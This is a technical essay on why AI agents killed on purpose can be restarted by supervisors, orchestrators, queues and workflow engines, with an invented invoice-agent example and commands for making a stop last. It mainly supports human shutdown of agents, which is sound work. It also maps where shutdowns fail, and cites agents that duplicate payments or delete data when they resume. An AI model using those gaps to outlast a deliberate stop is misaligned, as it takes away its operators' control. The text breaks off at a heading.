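# Automatic crash recovery and the deliberate shutdown of AI agents

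## Why an agent that has been shut down can start again

Automatic crash recovery restarts a failed program without waiting for a person to notice. Web services have depended on it for decades, and developers now use it for AI agents. An agent here is a language model together with the program that runs its tool calls, working through many steps with little human input. Crash recovery responds when a program ends, whatever the cause, so it can restart an agent that a person shut down on purpose.

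The documentation of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents on one's own computer, shows how this can happen. OpenClaw's central process, the Gateway, connects the user, the model and the tools. Suppose an operator sees the agent doing something wrong and kills the Gateway with SIGKILL, the Unix signal that ends a process immediately, with no chance to react. On a Mac where the desktop app hosts the Gateway, the app restarts a crashed Gateway after one second, and after 2, 4 and 8 seconds if it keeps failing, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway on macOS*. The new Gateway finds from stored records that the previous one did not close normally and that a run was under way, so it sends the agent a message. According to OpenClaw's *Restart recovery*, the message begins "The Gateway restarted while you were working. Resume your work" and then tells the agent to check files, processes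 and external actions before repeating anything. The agent continues from its saved conversation because other programs restarted it and told it to, even though the model did nothing to resist the shutdown.

### The harness, and why agents survive crashes

The harness is the program around the model. It sends requests to the model, runs the tools the model calls, stores the session (the log of everything that has happened so far) and recovers from failures. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness sends it the relevant history each time. Any harness that can read the log can therefore easily restart the agent and continue its work, on the same machine or another.

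Developers have good reason to want automatic crash recovery, because a long task consists of many calls and each of them can fail. In an example from *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026), a user's requests take 18 calls to the model and 13 to tools. The model's provider may reject a call because of a rate limit, the model may return a reply that the harness cannot parse, and a tool may return an error or never respond. If each of those 31 calls had an independent 1% chance of failing (a figure chosen only for illustration), more than a quarter of runs would have at least one failure. Without saved progress, each of those runs might have to start over.

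Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also runs a hosted agent service. Its engineers first put the session, the harness, and the sandbox in which the agent's code runs into one container, an isolated environment on a server. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that when a container failed, the session was lost. The engineers then moved the session log out of the harness and the harness out of the container. Now, when a harness fails, a new one starts with the session's identifier, fetches the log and resumes from the last event. When a container fails, the harness reports a tool error to Claude, which can retry in a new container.

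Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the old design with the phrase "when the container dies, the run dies with it". This was a defect for customers, who lost the run they were waiting on, but it let someone shut an agent down by killing a single container. In the new design the run can continue after its container dies, so a crash no longer ends the customer's work, and killing the container is no longer enough to stop the agent.

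### Crash-only software

Candea and Fox (2003) made a classic case for such designs in *Crash-Only Software*, a short paper on Internet services. They argued that a program should stop only by crashing and start only by recovering.

"Crash-Only Software" argues that software has to be able to recover from a crash anyway, because no one can build a system that never crashes. A separate procedure for orderly shutdown is then extra code to maintain, with more room for bugs. It may not be faster either. In an informal comparison, a Red Hat 8 machine took 104 seconds to reboot cleanly and 75 seconds to reboot after a crash, while Windows XP took 61 seconds and 48 seconds respectively. The crashes lost no important data.

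Crash-only systems are more reliable partly because they run their recovery code at every start. Recovery code normally runs only in emergencies, which are rare and hard to simulate, so its bugs stay hidden until it is needed. Faults are also simpler to handle, because the system can turn any fault it detects into a crash, and each component then has to recover from only one kind of failure. When recovery is quick, the system can also restart a component that might be faulty without waiting for confirmation. Candea and Fox point out that leaving such a component running may risk more downtime than restarting a healthy one. In tests with injected faults, their early prototype completed 78% more client requests than a version without these component restarts.

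Candea and Fox also put the off switch outside the component. Killing a Unix process with SIGKILL, or powering off the virtual machine it runs on, uses none of the component's own code, so it works even if that code is faulty. This is useful to anyone who has to stop an agent, because the switch works just as well on an agent that is confused or uncooperative. The difficulty is that if every start is a recovery, whatever starts the agent next will try to resume the interrupted work.

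Candea and Fox's design assumes that the system can safely repeat most requests. These requests must be idempotent, meaning that carrying one out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. The proposal is also limited to short tasks inside a single data center. Agents strain both assumptions, because their tasks can run for hours and reach into services that other companies own.

An agent that resumes from a checkpoint (saved progress from which interrupted work can continue) may also repeat actions it has already taken. Services usually catch duplicates by recognizing a request they have seen before, but the resumed model writes its request afresh, with small differences, so the service treats it as new. In tests with simulated services reported in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), all ten runs that returned to a checkpoint committed an action twice, while none of the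 ten runs without a checkpoint did. Ten runs on one model is a small test, but *ACRFence* also surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs of ten models in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps. They looked for cases where a block of agent-written code failed after some of its changes had taken effect, and the agent rewrote the block and continued. They estimate, after weighting, that 24.6% of these partial executions led to a harmful recovery whose damage remained at the end of the run (30 of 143 cases in the raw sample). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated an effect, and the rest deleted user data or made a wrong change, such as ordering the wrong product. None of these agents had been killed, so the figure doesn't estimate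 how often restarts do harm, but it does show that it is unsafe to assume an agent can resume where it stopped. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) surveys newer recovery systems that track which effects have already been sent, and concludes that none removes the need to reconcile those effects with the outside service.

The other assumption, which Candea and Fox hardly needed to state, is that someone outside the system wants the service up. In their architecture, a component that gets no answer from a peer in time reports the peer as failed, and a recovery agent (an ordinary program with no language model) may restart it. Requests do expire, retries have a maximum, and a watchdog ends any computation that fails to renew its time-limited right to run. But the paper describes no way for an operator to mark a component as permanently off, and a web shop whose owner wants it open at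 all hours had little need for one.

### What the death of a process reveals

A supervisor is a process that monitors another process and restarts it when that process ends. On a Unix system, the supervisor receives either an exit code or the number of the signal that killed the process. The signal number is the same whether an operator killed the process or the operating system killed it because memory ran out.

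If the main thread of OpenClaw's Gateway makes no progress for five minutes, a second thread kills the whole process with SIGKILL, and OpenClaw relies on the supervisor to start a new one. An operator who sends SIGKILL to end the agent is therefore sending the same signal that OpenClaw uses to trigger its own restart.

An orderly shutdown leaves more evidence, because the process has time to finish its writes and record that it closed cleanly. But that record doesn't show whether anyone meant the work to end, since people also shut programs down in an orderly way to update them or move them to another machine, and then want the work back. When the Gateway starts again after an orderly stop, it tells the interrupted sessions to resume, unless its operator has used a separate setting to mark the old work as no longer needed. Ordinary software behaves similarly. In *Can we disable KeepAlive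 temporarily for launchctl?*, a question on Apple's developer forum, a programmer describes sending a process SIGTERM, the signal that asks a program to exit, and seeing macOS's service manager relaunch it at once.

A component on another machine has even less information. It can detect only that the process has stopped responding, and it cannot tell whether the process has died, is running slowly, or has lost its network connection.

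The termination of a process does not show whether anyone intended it. Treating every termination as a crash is still a sensible default for most software, because most unexpected terminations are crashes and restarting a web server needlessly takes only a few seconds. But when someone has stopped an agent because it was doing damage, restarting it could let it do more.

The operator in the opening case should have used the command that supervisors generally provide for a lasting stop. But that command reaches only one supervisor, and an agent may have several other components that can start it or resume its work. Each of these is a restart source, and each needs to receive notice of the shutdown decision from something other than the dead process.

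### Crashes, deliberate stops and unwanted restarts

A **crash** is an end that nobody decided on, such as one caused by a bug, a lost machine or exhausted memory. A **deliberate stop** is an authorised decision that an agent or a piece of its work must end and not continue until someone permits it. An **unwanted restart** occurs when the agent or its work resumes after a deliberate stop without permission.

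By this definition, a deliberate stop is a decision, and killing a process is only one way to carry it out. An engineer who kills an agent so that it comes back with new settings has not made a deliberate stop, because the engineer wants it to restart. The operator in the OpenClaw case did make one, if the operator had the authority, and the app's restart a second later was unwanted even though every component worked as its developers intended. The definition of an unwanted restart also covers the agent's work, so the stop has still failed if the original process stays dead but a different copy finishes the job.

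A person who says "shut it down" may mean the agent's process, its task or its permission to act. The process is the running program, with its memory and open connections. The task is the work the process was doing, which usually exists as a record in a log, queue or database. The permission consists of the keys, tokens and account rights that make other systems accept the agent's requests.

An agent's process, task and permission can each end while the others continue. Killing the process leaves the task on record and the keys valid, so a replacement process can pick up the task and use the same keys. Cancelling the task leaves the process running and ready for the next one. Withdrawing permission may leave the process running and the task open, but outside systems will refuse the agent's requests. This matters most when the other two kinds of stop fail. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations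 Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that an instruction to stop is worth little if the agent can still use its tools. Permission can also affect whether work resumes. When OpenClaw has recorded who requested an interrupted piece of work, it rechecks that person's access before resuming and does not resume the work if the access has been revoked.

The reason for the stop determines which of the three to end. If an instruction was wrong, cancelling the task may be enough. If someone has stolen the agent's keys, the permission has to end first, because the thief can use the keys whether or not the agent is running.

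### An invented example: the invoice agent

The following sections share one example, in which the company, agent and figures are all invented. The company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order, and instructs the bank to pay. It runs as three replicas (interchangeable copies of the same program), each with a credential that the bank accepts.

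An orchestrator, a system that runs programs across many machines, keeps the three replicas running. Each replica takes invoices from a queue, and if it does not report an invoice as finished in time, the queue offers that invoice to any free replica. A workflow engine stores every completed step of a payment, so another replica can continue from the last one after a failure. A schedule also starts a run each night for invoices that have fallen due.

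| Restart source | What it does | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Restarts a replica after a crash, with longer waits when crashes repeat | Waits of up to 5 minutes |
| Queue | Delivers an unfinished invoice again | After 15 minutes |
| Workflow engine | Retries an interrupted step | Within 1 hour |
| Schedule | Starts a new run | At 02:00 |

Each of the four keeps its own records, and none of them consults the others before it acts.

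## Stopping processes and replicas that are restarted automatically

Several layers of software can often restart an agent. A supervisor on the machine monitors the process, which may run in a container with its own supervisor. An orchestrator may keep several containers running across many machines, and a cloud provider may replace a machine that disappears. An outer layer can restart the agent even after an inner layer has stopped it correctly.

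Supervisors and orchestrators use different methods to decide whether to restart a process. Unless it has received a stop command, a supervisor uses how the process ended to determine whether the stop was intentional. An operator can therefore stop a supervised process by giving the supervisor a stop command, or sometimes by ending the process in a way that the supervisor treats as intentional. An orchestrator ignores how the process ended. It stores a description of what should be running, called the desired state, and starts whatever is missing, so an operator has to change the desired state to stop a process.

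### systemd: how the process ended

systemd starts and supervises the other programs on most Linux machines. A program that it supervises is a service, and a line beginning `Restart=` in the service's configuration file sets the restart policy, the rule by which the supervisor decides whether to start an ended process again. The manual page that systemd provides for services gives `no` as the default and recommends `on-failure` for services that run for a long time. An agent that has to survive crashes will probably run under `on-failure` or `always`.

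| How the process ended | `on-success` | `on-failure` | `on-abnormal` | `always` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit code 0, or death by SIGTERM | Restart | Stays down | Stays down | Restart |
| Any other exit code | Stays down | Restart | Stays down | Restart |
| Death by SIGKILL | Stays down | Restart | Restart | Restart |
| Out of memory | Stays down | Restart | Restart | Restart |

Under `on-failure`, systemd counts a death by SIGTERM as a clean exit and leaves the service down, but it counts a death by SIGKILL as a failure and restarts the service, by default after a tenth of a second. An operator who sends SIGTERM and then resorts to SIGKILL because the process is slow to exit therefore causes a restart. systemd recognises memory exhaustion as a separate cause of death, but `on-failure` restarts the service in both cases.

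SIGTERM isn't a reliable way to stop an agent either. A program can catch the signal, save its work and exit with its own code. If the agent's harness exits with code 1 because the signal interrupted a request to the model, systemd treats the exit as a failure and restarts the harness. Under `Restart=always`, systemd restarts the service whatever the signal or exit code.

A developer can make the inference more reliable by reserving an exit code for deliberate stops. The setting `RestartPreventExitStatus=` lists exit codes and signals after which systemd leaves the service down, regardless of the restart policy. The harness could exit with the reserved code whenever an operator tells it to stop for good, but this works only while the harness is healthy enough to choose its exit code. Adding SIGKILL to the list would cover a hung harness that has to be killed, but it would also suppress the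 restarts that some programs, such as OpenClaw's Gateway, trigger by killing themselves.

### systemd: stop, disable and mask

`systemctl stop` avoids the inference because systemd doesn't restart a process that dies while systemd itself is stopping the service, under any of these settings. Unless the service defines its own stop procedure, the command sends SIGTERM, then SIGKILL if the service is still running after a time limit. The limit is 90 seconds by default, which is long for an agent that is doing damage, but an administrator can shorten it for a particular service. `systemctl kill` only sends a signal, so the restart policy still applies if the process then exits.

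The next boot will start a stopped service again if an administrator has enabled it, which means linking it into the startup sequence. A timer or a socket (a unit that listens for network connections on the service's behalf) may start it sooner. According to systemd's *systemctl(1)*, the stop command prints a warning naming any units that can still trigger the service. This is only a partial list of the remaining restart sources. `systemctl list-dependencies --reverse` shows other services that would start the agent as a dependency, but only those that systemd has loaded into memory.

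An administrator can use `systemctl disable` to keep the service from starting at boot. This removes the startup links but doesn't end a running process unless the administrator adds `--now`. Linux Audit points out that a disabled service may still start because another service depends on it.

`systemctl mask` blocks those routes as well. It links the service's name to `/dev/null`, a device that is always empty, so every attempt to start the service fails, including a manual one. Fedora Magazine's *systemd* adds that a masked service doesn't run at boot even to satisfy a dependency. The mask lasts until someone removes it or, with the `--runtime` option, until the next reboot. Like `disable`, it doesn't stop a running process unless the administrator adds `--now`.

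Masking often fails for software that a company wrote itself, including home-made agents. The command creates a file in `/etc/systemd/system`, which it can't do if a file of the same name already exists there, and administrators usually put their own services in that directory. Masking works for vendor software installed elsewhere. An operator who plans to rely on masking should test it before an emergency. The command `systemctl revert`, which discards local changes to a service, also removes its mask.

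A check in the service's own configuration can also keep a home-made agent from being restarted. Debian's copy of the systemd manual describes conditions and assertions that systemd tests before each start. With the line `AssertPathExists=!/etc/invoice-agent.stopped`, for example, systemd refuses to start the agent while that file exists, and reports an error. The operator creates the file and then stops the service. The file is on disk, so it remains after a reboot.

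`systemctl freeze` immediately suspends all of a service's processes without ending them, so it does not trigger the restart policy, and the processes stay in memory. But systemd thaws a service just before stopping it, so a frozen agent can run again during the time allowed for an orderly exit.

### systemd: when a stopped service comes back

Since version 249, systemd has had a setting that can immediately undo an ordinary stop. While a unit that lists another under `Upholds=` is up, systemd starts the listed unit whenever it is inactive or failed, even if an operator has just stopped it. Debian's manual describes this as a way to keep services running "whatever happens". To keep an agent stopped, the operator has to stop the upholding unit first, or block the agent from starting with a mask or an assertion.

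systemd also limits how often a service may start, and an operator can mistake the effect of that limit for a successful stop. The defaults that systemd documents allow five starts within ten seconds, with a pause of 100 milliseconds before each automatic restart. An agent that crashes as soon as it starts uses up its allowance in about half a second, and systemd then leaves it down. The limit is much less use against an agent that runs for a few seconds each time. If its starts are more than two seconds apart, six of them never fall within ten seconds, so an operator could keep killing it and systemd would keep restarting it.

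Once the interval has passed, a timer, a socket or a person can start a service that had reached the limit, and the restart policy then applies to it again.

### Docker: stops that end with the daemon's next restart

Docker runs programs in containers, which are supervised by a background program called the Docker daemon. Docker's *Start containers automatically* lists four restart policies. Under the default, `no`, Docker does not restart containers automatically. Under `on-failure`, it restarts a container that exited with a non-zero code, up to a maximum number of attempts if the user has set one. Under `always` and `unless-stopped`, it restarts a container that exited, whatever its exit code.

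If someone stops a container with `docker stop`, Docker suspends its restart policy. If the Docker daemon later restarts, it starts the container again under the `always` policy but leaves it stopped under `unless-stopped`.

The daemon restarts every time the machine reboots. If an operator stops an agent on Friday and the machine installs updates and reboots on Sunday night, the `always` policy starts the agent again without anyone having decided that it should run. The operator can prevent this by changing the existing container's restart policy with `docker update --restart`.

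The operator has to stop the container through Docker. If they instead kill its main process from the host machine with SIGKILL, the Docker daemon receives only an exit code and restarts the container under every policy except `no`. The policies take effect only after a container has been up for at least ten seconds. If a test kills an agent's container sooner than that, the container may stay down, but this doesn't show whether Docker would restart it if it were killed an hour later.

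Docker warns users not to combine its restart policies with a supervisor on the host, because the two conflict. For example, a systemd service might start the agent's container and wait for it to finish. When the operator runs `docker stop`, Docker correctly leaves the container down, but the waiting process also ends. If the service has the setting `Restart=always`, systemd then runs the start command again. Docker treats this as a manual start, which it allows for a stopped container.

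### Erlang: exit reasons and repeated failures

Ericsson developed the programming language Erlang for telephone exchanges. Erlang's standard libraries, known as OTP, include supervisors that work inside a program. Their child processes are much lighter than operating-system processes, and a program may contain thousands of them, arranged in a tree in which supervisors watch other supervisors.

An Erlang process ends with a reason, which carries more information than a Unix signal. Erlang's *supervisor behaviour* defines three restart types. A supervisor always restarts a `permanent` child, which is the default, and never restarts a `temporary` one. It restarts a `transient` child only if the child ends abnormally, with a reason other than `normal`, `shutdown` or `shutdown` with an added explanation. The supervisor therefore doesn't restart a transient agent process that finishes its task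 and exits normally, but does restart one that somebody kills unconditionally. Elixir, a related language, has the same mechanism, and its *Supervisor behaviour* states that the restart type controls what the supervisor should consider a successful termination.

By default, an Erlang supervisor allows one restart within five seconds. If more are needed, it terminates all its children and then itself, with the exit reason `shutdown`. A supervisor that terminates after repeated crashes therefore has the same exit reason as one that was ordered to stop, so the reason alone doesn't show whether the stop was deliberate.

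Because of this limit, which Erlang calls restart intensity, repeatedly killing one process can also restart others. If an operator kills a permanent agent process twice within five seconds, its supervisor shuts down along with every other process under that supervisor. If the next supervisor up treats the one that shut down as permanent, it restarts the whole group, including the agent.

An operator deliberately stops a child process by calling `terminate_child`, which ends the child but keeps its entry in the supervisor's list. Under the strategy `one_for_all`, the crash of one child makes the supervisor restart all of them, and the terminated child can return with the rest. Calling `delete_child` as well removes the entry, but if the supervisor itself restarts, it rebuilds its list from the program's code and starts every child named there. To stop a child permanently, the operator has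 to change the code or the data that the code reads.

### Ray: a restart option in the kill command

Ray distributes Python programs across many machines. Its actors are worker processes that keep data in memory between calls, so an agent could run in one. Ray's *Actor Fault Tolerance* states that crashed actors are not restarted automatically by default, but a developer can set `max_restarts` to a positive number, or to −1 for unlimited restarts. Ray then recreates a crashed actor's state by rerunning its constructor, the code that sets the actor up. If the constructor loads a checkpoint, the agent may continue its earlier work.

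Ray's kill command lets the caller choose whether an actor may restart. An operator, or any part of the program that holds a reference to the actor, can call `ray.kill`, and the process exits at once without running its exit handlers. Ray's *Terminating Actors* explains that the actor restarts after this call only if it has a non-zero `max_restarts` and the caller has passed `no_restart=False`. By default, therefore, the call permanently stops even an actor with unlimited restarts. A Unix signal has no such option, and Ray treats a process killed by one as having crashed.

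The distinction matters most for detached actors, which keep running after the part of the program that created them ends. Shutting down the program that launched an agent therefore doesn't stop the agent if it runs as a detached actor. Ray restarts a detached actor after each crash until the actor reaches its restart limit or someone destroys the actor or the whole cluster.

Destroying the cluster may not stop its actors permanently either. Ray clusters often run on Kubernetes, an orchestrator, where a controller called RayService manages them. Ray's *Add End-to-End Fault Tolerance* says this controller checks the cluster's health and restarts it after a crash. The application that starts in the new cluster can create its actors again, and the earlier `ray.kill` does not prevent this.

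### Kubernetes: comparing the desired state with the actual state

Kubernetes runs containers across a group of machines. Its smallest unit is the pod, one or more containers that run together on the same machine. In the invented invoice example, each of the three replicas is a pod. The company set the number of replicas to three in an object called a Deployment, which Kubernetes stores in its central database. The Deployment creates a second object, a ReplicaSet, which only keeps the number of pods at three.

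Programs called controllers repeatedly compare these declarations with the pods that exist. If a ReplicaSet specifies three pods and only two exist, the controller creates one. If four exist, it deletes one. It replaces a missing pod in the same way whether the cause was a power failure, a bug or an operator's command. This makes the system robust, because a controller that has been down for an hour can catch up by comparing the two numbers. It also means that an operator can't lastingly reduce the number of pods by ending one, because the controller will replace it.

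An operator who has just noticed a wrong payment might try to stop the invoice agent at three different points.

**Killing the process.** The operator opens a shell on the machine and kills the agent's process. The kubelet, the Kubernetes program that supervises the containers on each machine, then restarts the container in the same pod. Pods in a Deployment must have the restart policy `Always`, so this happens whether the process ended with SIGTERM, SIGKILL or exit code 0.

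**Deleting the pod.** When the operator runs `kubectl delete pod`, Kubernetes sends SIGTERM, allows 30 seconds by default and then sends SIGKILL. The kubelet doesn't restart the container, because its pod is being deleted. But the ReplicaSet now has too few pods, so its controller creates a new one, possibly on another machine. The controller doesn't wait for the old pod to finish, so both copies of the agent may run at once for up to half a minute. A pod created directly, without a Deployment or another controller, is not replaced after deletion.

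The operator sets the Deployment to zero replicas by running `kubectl scale deployment/invoice-agent --replicas=0`. This changes the declaration itself, so the ReplicaSet's target falls to zero and its controller deletes all three pods, giving each the usual 30 seconds to end. Kubernetes stores the zero in its database, so it persists if any machine reboots or any controller restarts.

The operator should set the replica count to zero on the Deployment, not on its ReplicaSet. If someone sets the ReplicaSet to zero and leaves the Deployment at three, the Deployment's controller raises the ReplicaSet back to three. Deleting the Deployment also ends the pods, but it removes the object where a colleague could see that the agent exists and is currently set to zero replicas.

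Agents that perform one long task may run as a Kubernetes Job, which does not maintain a permanent number of replicas. The Job controller replaces failed pods, with a default limit of six retries. An operator can keep the agent stopped by setting the Job's `suspend` field to true, which ends its running pods and prevents new ones until someone sets the field back to false.

A machine that has lost its connection to the rest of the cluster doesn't receive the instruction to reduce the number of replicas to zero. The kubelet on that machine keeps following its last instructions and restarts the container after crashes. If the machine can still reach the internet, the agent can continue making payments through the bank even after `kubectl scale` has succeeded. If the desired number of replicas is above zero, Kubernetes by default also begins to replace the lost pods on other machines after about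 five minutes without contact.

### Restart delays and exit codes in Kubernetes

The kubelet restarts a container quickly after its first crash and more slowly if the crashes continue. The waits are normally 10 seconds, then 20, 40, 80 and 160, up to a maximum of five minutes. If the container runs for ten minutes without trouble, the next crash starts the sequence over. In recent versions, administrators can shorten the maximum.

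An operator who keeps killing the process can mistake these waits for a successful shutdown. The process restarts almost immediately after the first kill, ten seconds after the second, and five minutes after the seventh. During those five minutes, no agent process runs and no payment goes out, so the killing seems to have worked. But the pod still exists, and its status, `CrashLoopBackOff`, means that the kubelet is waiting before it tries again.

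Until recently, the kubelet could distinguish only between success and failure when it applied a restart policy. Kubernetes 1.34, released in August 2025, let each container have its own restart policy and rules for particular exit codes, at first as an experimental feature. A developer could set the policy to `Never` and add a rule that restarts the container after any exit code except 42. The harness would exit with 42 when an operator told it to stop, and the kubelet would leave the container down. A process killed by SIGKILL produces code 137, so the kubelet would restart it.

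Exit-code rules let Kubernetes use a container's exit code to decide whether to restart it, much as systemd does with `RestartPreventExitStatus=`. The rules affect only the kubelet, though. Once all the containers in a pod have ended for good, the pod counts as finished, and a ReplicaSet configured for three running pods replaces it even if the exit code was 42. The rules can help with a standalone pod, but to stop a Deployment the operator still has to set its replica count to zero.

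### Autoscalers at zero

An autoscaler changes the desired number of replicas as the load changes, so both it and the operator write to that field. The standard autoscaler in Kubernetes, the HorizontalPodAutoscaler, checks a measurement such as processor use every 15 seconds by default. It multiplies the current number of replicas by the ratio of the measured value to the target value and rounds up. With three replicas at 90% processor use and a target of 60%, it calculates 3 × 90/60 = 4.5 and sets the desired number to five.

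When there are zero replicas, the same calculation always gives zero. Kubernetes also explicitly stops the autoscaler from adjusting a Deployment that someone has set to zero while the autoscaler's minimum is at least one. Autoscaling resumes when someone sets the number above zero. An operator can therefore stop the invoice agent by setting it to zero, but can't rely on reducing it to one as a precaution. If the autoscaler's minimum is three, it will soon add two replicas back.

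Other autoscalers are designed to start replicas from zero. KEDA, a widely used addition to Kubernetes, can run no replicas while a queue is empty and start one when work arrives. It would restart the invoice agent after a stop, because the three stopped replicas leave unfinished invoices in the queue and new ones arrive. KEDA checks the queue every 30 seconds by default and, if it finds work, raises the number of replicas from zero to one or more. To keep the agent stopped, the operator has to use KEDA's own pause setting, which can hold the number at zero regardless of the queue. The standard autoscaler can also restart a stopped agent on clusters where administrators have allowed it a minimum of zero.

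### Configuration repositories that undo a manual change

Many companies keep the configuration of their clusters in a Git repository, where engineers review every change. A synchronisation tool compares the cluster with the repository and applies the differences to the cluster. This creates two levels of desired state, because the tool makes the Deployment match the file in the repository and Kubernetes then makes the pods match the Deployment.

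Suppose the file for the invoice agent contains `replicas: 3`, and the operator manually sets the Deployment to zero, which ends all three pods. Flux and Argo CD, the two best-known synchronisation tools, can both restore the replicas. Flux normally does so at its next regular comparison, at an interval the company has chosen. Argo CD does so within seconds if the company has turned on its self-heal option.

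Without self-heal, Argo CD leaves the manual change alone until the next synchronisation. That may be the more dangerous case, because the stop holds long enough for the operator to confirm it. Two days later, a colleague who may never have heard of the stop might merge an unrelated change to the same application, such as a longer timeout. Argo CD then applies the whole file, including the line that sets the replica count to three, and the agent starts again.

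The lasting solution is to change the replica count in the repository, but review can take hours, and the agent may be paying the wrong suppliers in the meantime. To stop the agent sooner, an operator can pause synchronisation, set the Deployment to zero replicas, commit that count to the repository and then resume synchronisation. If the file omits the replica count, the tool has no number to restore and the conflict does not arise. Companies often omit it anyway so that an autoscaler can control the count.

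The setting that pauses synchronisation may come from a repository. In Argo CD, one application can manage the definitions of others, and may turn their automatic synchronisation back on after an operator pauses it. The operator then has to make the change in the managing application.

### Cloud groups that replace machines

Even if an agent has a machine to itself, switching off the machine may not stop the agent for long if the machine belongs to an instance group. Cloud providers offer these groups to keep a declared number of virtual machines running, on the same principle as a ReplicaSet. When someone terminates a machine in an Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling group, the group launches another to restore the declared number. Shutting the machine down without deleting it normally has the same result, because a machine that isn't running counts as unhealthy and the group replaces it. Google's managed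 instance groups likewise recreate a machine that someone deletes without going through the group.

The replacement machine starts from a standard image or template. If that image starts the agent at boot, the agent runs again on a machine where no one has stopped it. A systemd mask, a disabled service and the record of a `docker stop` are each stored on one machine's disk, so they disappear when the group replaces that machine and its disk. Even a mask, the strongest stop that systemd offers, can be lost this way after a failed health check.

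To stop the machines in an Amazon Auto Scaling group and keep them stopped, an operator sets the group's desired, minimum and maximum number of machines to zero. The minimum has to be zero because the desired number can't be below it. Setting the maximum to zero prevents a scaling rule or scheduled change from raising the desired number again, as long as the limits stay unchanged. The configuration tool that created the group may restore all three numbers from its own files the next time an engineer runs it.

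The table below shows the result of each command when the operator does nothing else. The Docker and systemd results are for a machine that keeps its disk.

| Command or action | Result | Does the stop survive a reboot or controller restart? |
|---|---|---|
| SIGTERM to a systemd service under `on-failure` | Service stays down if the program dies from the signal or exits with code 0 | No, if the service starts at boot |
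| SIGKILL to the same service | systemd restarts it after 100 ms by default | There is no stop |
| `systemctl stop` | Service stays down until a person or another unit starts it | No, if the service starts at boot |
| `systemctl disable --now` | Service ends and loses its startup links | Yes, unless another unit starts it |
| `systemctl mask --now` | Service ends and every later start fails | Yes, but the command typically fails for home-made services |
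| `docker stop` under `always` | Container stays down for now | No |
| `docker stop` under `unless-stopped` | Container stays down | Yes |
| Erlang `terminate_child` | Child ends, but its entry remains | No, if the program's code lists the child |
| `ray.kill` with default options | Actor ends without a restart | Not if a restarted application creates the actor again |
| Killing a process in a Deployment's pod | The kubelet restarts the container | There is no stop |
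| `kubectl delete pod` in a Deployment | The ReplicaSet's controller creates a new pod | There is no stop |
| `kubectl scale` to zero | All pods end | Yes, unless an autoscaler or synchronisation tool raises the number |
| Terminating a machine in an instance group | The group launches another machine | There is no stop |
| Setting an Amazon group's minimum, desired and maximum numbers to zero | The group ends all its machines | Yes, until someone or a configuration tool changes the numbers |

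## Stopping work that queues, schedules and workflow engines resume

Setting the invoice agent to zero replicas ends every process that was paying suppliers, as long as the operator makes sure no other tool restores the old number. But the unpaid invoices remain in the queue, the half-finished payments in the workflow engine, and the nightly run on the schedule. These records are stored outside the agent's processes, so the work can continue after those processes end.

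*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes a piece of work, such as paying one invoice, from the attempts to complete it. Each attempt belongs to a worker, a process that carries out tasks, so killing the worker ends only that attempt. To end the work, the operator has to change the record that causes the next attempt.

### Queues that redeliver unfinished tasks

A queue stores tasks as messages until workers have dealt with them. In Amazon SQS, a queue service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a worker requests a message and receives a copy, while SQS hides the original from other workers. The worker deletes the message after carrying out the task. If the worker stops before deleting it, the message becomes visible again after a set time, the visibility timeout, and SQS gives it to the next worker that requests one. The timeout is 30 seconds by default, according to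 AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*. A worker on a long task can keep extending it, up to 12 hours after first receiving the message.

SQS acts on the missing deletion alone, so a killed worker, a crashed worker and a very slow one all lead to redelivery.

An orderly shutdown can even bring the task back sooner. A worker can make a message immediately available to other workers by setting its timeout to zero, and a careful developer may program the harness to do this whenever it receives SIGTERM. During a software update, the next worker then doesn't have to wait. But if an operator stopped a replica because it was about to pay a fraudulent invoice, another replica can pick up the same invoice immediately.

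The queue in the invented example has a timeout of 15 minutes. If a replica takes an invoice at 10:00 and the operator kills the replica at 10:05, the invoice becomes available again at 10:15. If no replicas are running, the invoice stays in the queue until someone starts one or the message expires. SQS keeps messages for four days by default and 14 days at most.

Deleting the message stops the queue from delivering the task again. SQS accepts a deletion only with a token that it issues when a worker receives the message. The operator therefore usually has to wait for the invoice message to reappear, receive it as a worker would, and delete it or move it to a separate queue for inspection.

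Many companies also set up a dead-letter queue, to which SQS moves messages after a set number of failed attempts. An operator who keeps killing replicas may use up those attempts, and SQS then moves the invoice to the dead-letter queue. A colleague clearing a backlog of failures may well send it back with the AWS command that returns messages from a dead-letter queue to their original queue.

### Celery: which process the operator kills

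Celery is a task queue for Python programs. A Celery worker normally has a main process, which communicates with the queue, and child processes, which run the tasks. By default, the main process acknowledges a message just before the task starts. This removes the message from the queue, so a task that has begun never runs again. Developers of long tasks can instead choose late acknowledgement, where the worker acknowledges the message only after the task has finished.

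Celery's *Tasks* explains that even with late acknowledgement, the worker acknowledges the message if a signal kills the child process. Its reasons include the assumption that an administrator who deliberately kills a task doesn't want it to restart, and the risk that a task which has run out of memory may do so again. systemd's `on-failure` policy, however, restarts a service after SIGKILL, as the previous section described.

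The exception works only if the main process survives to send the acknowledgement. If the operator kills the whole worker or switches off its machine, the message stays unacknowledged and another worker receives it. The setting `task_reject_on_worker_lost` removes the exception.

| Celery settings | Running task after a signal kills its child process | Running task after SIGKILL to the whole worker |
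|---|---|---|
| Default | Does not run again | Does not run again |
| Late acknowledgement | Does not run again | Runs again |
| Late acknowledgement and `task_reject_on_worker_lost` | Runs again | Runs again |

*Configure Celery for reliable delivery*, a practitioner's guide, recommends the settings in the last row, which make sense for a developer who wants the agent to survive crashes. The delay before redelivery depends on the message broker, the server that holds the queue. According to Celery's *Glossary*, AMQP brokers such as RabbitMQ redeliver a task when the worker's connection closes, whereas Redis waits for a visibility timeout to expire. That timeout is an hour by default, so an operator who watches for half an hour may wrongly conclude that the task has ended.

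SIGTERM has a different drawback, because it makes a Celery worker finish its current tasks before it exits. If one task is to pay a whole list of invoices, the agent keeps paying until it finishes the list or someone sends SIGKILL.

### Celery's list of revoked tasks

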